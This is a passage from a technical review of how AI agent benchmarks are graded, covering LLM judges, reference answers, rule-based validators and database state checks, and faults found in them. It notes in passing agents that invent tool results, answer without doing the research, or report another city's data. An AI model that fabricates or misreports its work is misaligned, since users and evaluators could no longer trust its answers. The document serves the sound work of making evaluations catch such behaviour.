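### Judges that read the trace

Several 2026 benchmarks give their judges more evidence. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests agents in dialogues where a simulated user makes a request and then two follow-ups. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether web agents' answers are supported by what appeared on the screen. The table compares their judges with Gurram's best original judge and with the judge that evaluates agents in MM-ToolSandBox, the Apple benchmark by Ma and colleagues.

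| Judge | What it receives | κ with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gurram's GPT-4o-mini judge | The answer and a reference that describes the task | 0.54 |
| Gholami and colleagues | The request, its part of the dialogue, the tool calls and results, and the answer | 0.68 |
| Ma and colleagues | The whole conversation with all tool calls and results | 0.71 |
| Nam and colleagues | Text and visual details extracted from screenshots, a list of facts the agent had to check, and the answer | 0.86 |

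The table doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence, because the judge models, tasks and human labels also differ. EVIDENT includes a better test, which uses the same judge model on the same runs. Agreement with people was 89% to 97%, depending on the length of the run, when the judge read extracted evidence, and 58% to 72% when it worked from the screenshots. Both versions had access to the same screens, so the form of the evidence mattered as well as its presence.

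Extraction can also lose evidence. In one EVIDENT run, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted text left out the relevant details, so the judge could not confirm the claim.

The list of facts is useful because an answer can sound plausible even when the agent skipped the research. One agent recommended a data analytics course as suitable for beginners without searching the site or opening the course page. EVIDENT counts such an answer as completing the task but not as grounded. The Gemini-based agent succeeded on 83.2% of tasks when judged by outcome alone, but on 48.6% when the required evidence had to appear on screen and support the answer's main claims. This stricter standard deliberately rejects correct answers that the agent never verified.

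The judge in ToolTurns receives the tool results for the current request but not those from earlier in the dialogue. Suppose a user asks for a hotel's price and then asks what three nights would cost. An agent can correctly reuse the price it already found, but the judge has no tool result that supports it. All nine models scored lower on both follow-ups than on the first request, and the drop on the second follow-up ranged from 2 to 16 points. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of the drop comes from the missing evidence.

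An LLM judge's verdict also depends on what it is asked. In ToolTurns, the judge also scores the quality of each dialogue on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first of nine models on the combined score but eighth on the share of requests it resolved. Across the models, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23.

MM-ToolSandBox uses a stricter judge, which passes a run only if it meets all five criteria, including accurate information and no unwanted side effects. This makes the judge conservative, as the earlier comparison with human labels showed. Its scores are stable, with a standard deviation below 1.3 percentage points when it judges the same traces again. Two judges from other model families also ranked the agents almost identically.

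### Judges follow the reference they get

Adding gold values to an LLM judge's input helps only if the values are right. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check one argument of a tool call at a time. In one case, an agent looked up a rental car by an ID that it had correctly copied from an earlier search result. The judges were given only the first 1,000 of that result's 8,560 characters, which did not include the ID, and all four rejected the ID.

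To test the cause, the researchers built 257 tasks in which an earlier tool call returned a list of eight entries, one of them correct. In one version the correct entry came second, where the judge could read it, and in the other it came last, beyond the cut-off. A wrong entry was visible in both.

AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen right value above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The four judges reached an AUROC of 92% to 99.9% when the correct entry was visible, but only 40% to 49% when it was hidden. With the entry hidden, they tended to score the visible wrong value above the hidden right one, whereas a judge that merely lacked information should have become uncertain about every value.

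A careless search for evidence can make this worse. For 59 wrong argument values, the researchers searched the history for the proposed value and gave the judge the passages that contained it. Such passages always appear to support the proposed value, even when it is wrong. Three of the judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 values, while the largest judge accepted 2.

To remedy this, a separate model first read the complete history without seeing the agent's proposal, then wrote down what the argument should be and where the value came from. With this note added, AUROC in the test with the hidden entry rose to between 98.4% and 99.6%. The largest judge had 27 billion parameters, and the language-model judges ran without extended reasoning, so stronger judges may be less easily misled. But the results suggest caution about giving any judge the stored answers from an unaudited benchmark.

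### When the standard for judging judges is a program

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLM judges on lists of tool calls that five models had planned for 3,808 tasks. The judges saw the user's request, the available tools and the planned calls, with or without the correct sequence of calls. The study measured each judge's agreement with a program that scores the choice of tools, the argument names, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request.

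The program compares argument names but not their values, so a call for Delhi's weather would get full marks in a task about Mumbai.

Agreement with this program also has to be compared with a baseline. On the hardest version of the tasks, the plans by Llama-3.3-70B had an average program score of 84.5%. Agreement is one minus the average difference between the judge's scores and the program's, so a judge that gave every plan full marks would have agreed with the program by about 84.5%. Without the correct sequence, the six real judges scored 83.3% to 84.6%, which is almost no better than a judge that reads nothing. Verma and colleagues note that their prompt told judges without a reference to give full marks by default.

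Giving the judges the correct sequence raised agreement for some, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro. On medium and hard tasks, Gemini-2.5-Pro's agreement was the same whether it was given the correct sequence or one from an unrelated task. Its verdicts seem to have been affected more by having a reference than by what the reference contained.

A person then reviewed the program's 480 scores on 120 of the hardest tasks and corrected 35 of them. The table shows the judges' agreement before and after these corrections, with ranks in brackets.

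| Judge | Agreement with the program | Agreement with the corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% (1) | 74.3% (3) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2% (2) | 79.4% (1) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.0% (3) | 70.2% (5) |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7% (4) | 71.2% (4) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.3% (5) | 68.0% (6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.1% (6) | 74.5% (2) |

The two rankings correlate at only 0.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moves from last place to second. Many of the corrections involved extra arguments that the tool allowed but the stored sequence didn't contain.

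The new ranking is tentative. Only one person reviewed each task, and that person could see the program's scores, which may have discouraged disagreement. The drops in the judges' averages are also hard to reconcile with the number of corrections. Changing 35 of 480 scores can move a judge's average by at most 7.3 points, but four of the six judges fell by more than that. The safest conclusion is that a judge's rank can depend heavily on whether a program or a person sets the standard.

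### The structured validator's four checks

Gurram's validator uses no language model and no human labels. It applies four checks, and a run must pass all of them:

- **Tools.** The agent ran every required tool, in the required order if the order matters.
- **Arguments.** The arguments that the tool received match those the user's request calls for. If the harness changed Mumbai to Delhi, the validator uses Delhi.
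- **State.** For tasks that change something, such as a calendar, the successful changes are exactly the required ones. An agent that creates the same event twice fails.
- **Answer.** The answer contains every required value, and the correct tool results or the user's request support each value it mentions. Temperatures may differ by one degree, and the validator accepts unit conversions and simple averages.

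Suppose the weather tool returns 27 °C and light rain for Mumbai and 31 °C and light rain for Delhi. The table shows six possible runs of the Mumbai task. The state check doesn't apply, because reading the weather changes nothing.

| What the agent does | Tools | Arguments | State | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool for Mumbai and reports 27 °C | Pass | Pass | Not applicable | Pass | Correct |
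| Calls no tool and invents 31 °C | Fail | Fail | Not applicable | Fail | Wrong |
| Calls no tool and happens to write 27 °C | Fail | Fail | Not applicable | Pass | Wrong |
| Receives Delhi's weather after the harness changes the city, and reports 31 °C for Mumbai | Pass | Fail | Not applicable | Fail | Wrong |
| Receives Delhi's weather, notices, calls again for Mumbai and reports 27 °C | Pass | Pass | Not applicable | Pass | Correct |
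| Calls the tool for Mumbai but reports 31 °C | Pass | Pass | Not applicable | Fail | Wrong |

The lucky guess in the third run fails only because of the checks on tools and arguments. On 1,040 runs of read-only tasks, the answer check alone accepted 49.4%, and all the checks combined accepted 41.5%. About one in six answers with the right values therefore came from a run that failed the tool or argument checks.

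The validator still uses text patterns to extract values from ordinary sentences. It also checks values for the task as a whole. If a user asks for the weather in Mumbai and Delhi, an answer that swaps the two temperatures could pass because it contains only values that the tools returned.

### The need to replay tools

After a corrupted run, the validator can get the right temperature only by repeating the call with the correct city. Gurram's replay test, described earlier, showed that this works for tools that keep no state, except that forecast dates change with the day of the run.

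The calendar was an exception because runs shared one calendar, so one run could change it for another. For those tasks, the validator uses the result the agent received from a call with the correct arguments. It leaves out tasks without a clear gold value, such as general knowledge questions and requests with relative dates like "tomorrow". It could score 306 of the 450 normal runs that most of the models completed.

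When a tool calls a live service, a benchmark can save each result as it arrives and compare the agent's answer with it. This catches an agent that misreports or invents a result. It doesn't catch an agent that is asked about Mumbai's weather but looks up Delhi's and copies the result correctly into its answer, so the benchmark must also compare the arguments of the executed calls with the request.

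Even a simple comparison with saved results can go wrong. Gurram built a monitor that withheld an answer after a second tool error, or when the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. Of the GPT-4o-mini tasks that the validator could score, the monitor withheld answers on 186. The model had failed 100 of those tasks in a separate run without the monitor, while withholding the same number of answers at random would have covered about 130 failures. One fault was that the monitor treated list numbering and parts of dates as reported values.

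### When the expected actions are wrong

A validator that checks actions needs a record of the right actions. Gurram's task files stored this record as a sequence of tool calls, and the gold sequence contradicted the question in 38% of tasks. Besides the wrong products and forecast lengths described earlier, 58 tasks listed the wrong set of tools and 57 had the wrong appointment date. Some sequences did not account for a condition, such as an instruction to order a product only if it was in stock.

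The validator therefore derives the right calls from the request. The tasks came from 38 templates, so Gurram could write a small program for each one to extract the city, date or product. When the right action depends on a fact, such as which of two products is cheaper, the validator looks it up in the simulator. This approach would be much harder to apply to requests that people wrote freely.

### A state check that accepted almost everything

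Sometimes the expected result is correct but the program compares it with the wrong thing. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found this kind of fault while using τ-bench's database check.

τ-bench's scoring function calculates the expected database by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution. It doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because the function records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's harness scored each run again after the session had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution's result, so the harness was usually comparing that result with itself.

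Chen repeated the recorded tool calls on clean databases to correct the scores of 4,320 runs:

| | Original scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed the database check | 4,194 | 2,883 |
| Overall success rate | 94.3% | 65.5% |

These counts imply that the faulty check accepted at least 1,311 of the 1,437 runs with a wrong database, an FPR of 91% or more. Its J was therefore at most 0.09, even if it accepted every correct run. The check was almost as poor as a keyword search at telling right runs from wrong ones, although checking the final state sounds far more rigorous.

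The correction lowered the agents' scores by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first. As with a substring judge, the size of the error depended on the agent.

The same function can also contaminate traces. Chen cites a bug report that found that 1,523 of 2,334 records in a public archive of τ-bench airline runs ended with actions from the reference solution. In 58 records, the full reference sequence appeared although the agent had called no tool. An LLM judge that read such a trace could credit the agent with actions it never took.

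Scoring a failed run twice would have exposed the fault, because the run would fail the first time and pass the second. Chen built a set of similar tests, including runs with known outcomes, and planted faults in three evaluation programs to try it out. The tests detected 56 of the 63 faults. None of them detected a rule that was too lenient in matching numbers, so the text rules still need testing even after the database code is tested.

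### Combining the two

A benchmark can require a run to pass both a state check and an LLM judge. A run that fails the state check then fails overall, however convincing the agent's answer is. This suits tasks such as booking a flight, where the database shows whether the booking exists and the judge can assess what the agent told the customer.

If the two checks err independently, their combined TPR is the product of their individual TPRs, and the same holds for the FPR. The figures in the table are hypothetical, except for the strict judge's error rates, which are roughly those of the judge in MM-ToolSandBox.

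| Method | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 95% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Lenient LLM judge | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |
| State check and lenient judge | 86% | 6% | 0.80 |
| Strict LLM judge | 73% | 4% | 0.69 |
| State check and strict judge | 69% | 1% | 0.69 |

Adding the lenient judge to the state check improves on the state check alone because the judge removes many wrong acceptances while rejecting few correct runs. Adding the strict judge instead gives worse results than the state check alone because it rejects too many correct runs.

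Adding a second requirement can only turn passes into fails. In the τ²-Bench runs that Vaghasiya and colleagues audited, 8 of the 11 errors were wrong rejections, so also requiring a judge's approval could have corrected at most the other three. If the state check is required and its expected database is wrong, a correct run always fails.

Existing benchmarks combine LLM judges with other checks in different ways. In ToolTurns, a fixed rule fails a request without consulting the judge if the tools returned only placeholder descriptions instead of data. The rule decided 20 of 70,740 cases, so the LLM judge determines nearly all of the score. MM-ToolSandBox reports the judge's verdict and a score for the final state separately. The state score gives partial credit, so an agent with one wrong field can score well and still fail the task. GPT-5.4 had the highest state score, 0.865, but completed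 fewer tasks (41.5%) than Claude 4.5 Opus, which scored 0.848 and completed 48.8%.

Ma and colleagues did require both checks when they tested the tasks themselves. They gave a strong agent the expected changes and the list of tools, then had it attempt each task. A task passed only if the final state matched almost perfectly and the LLM judge accepted the run. Human reviewers then examined 300 tasks, including ones that had failed this test, to find out whether the task or the agent was at fault. They corrected about 50 tasks and removed 42.
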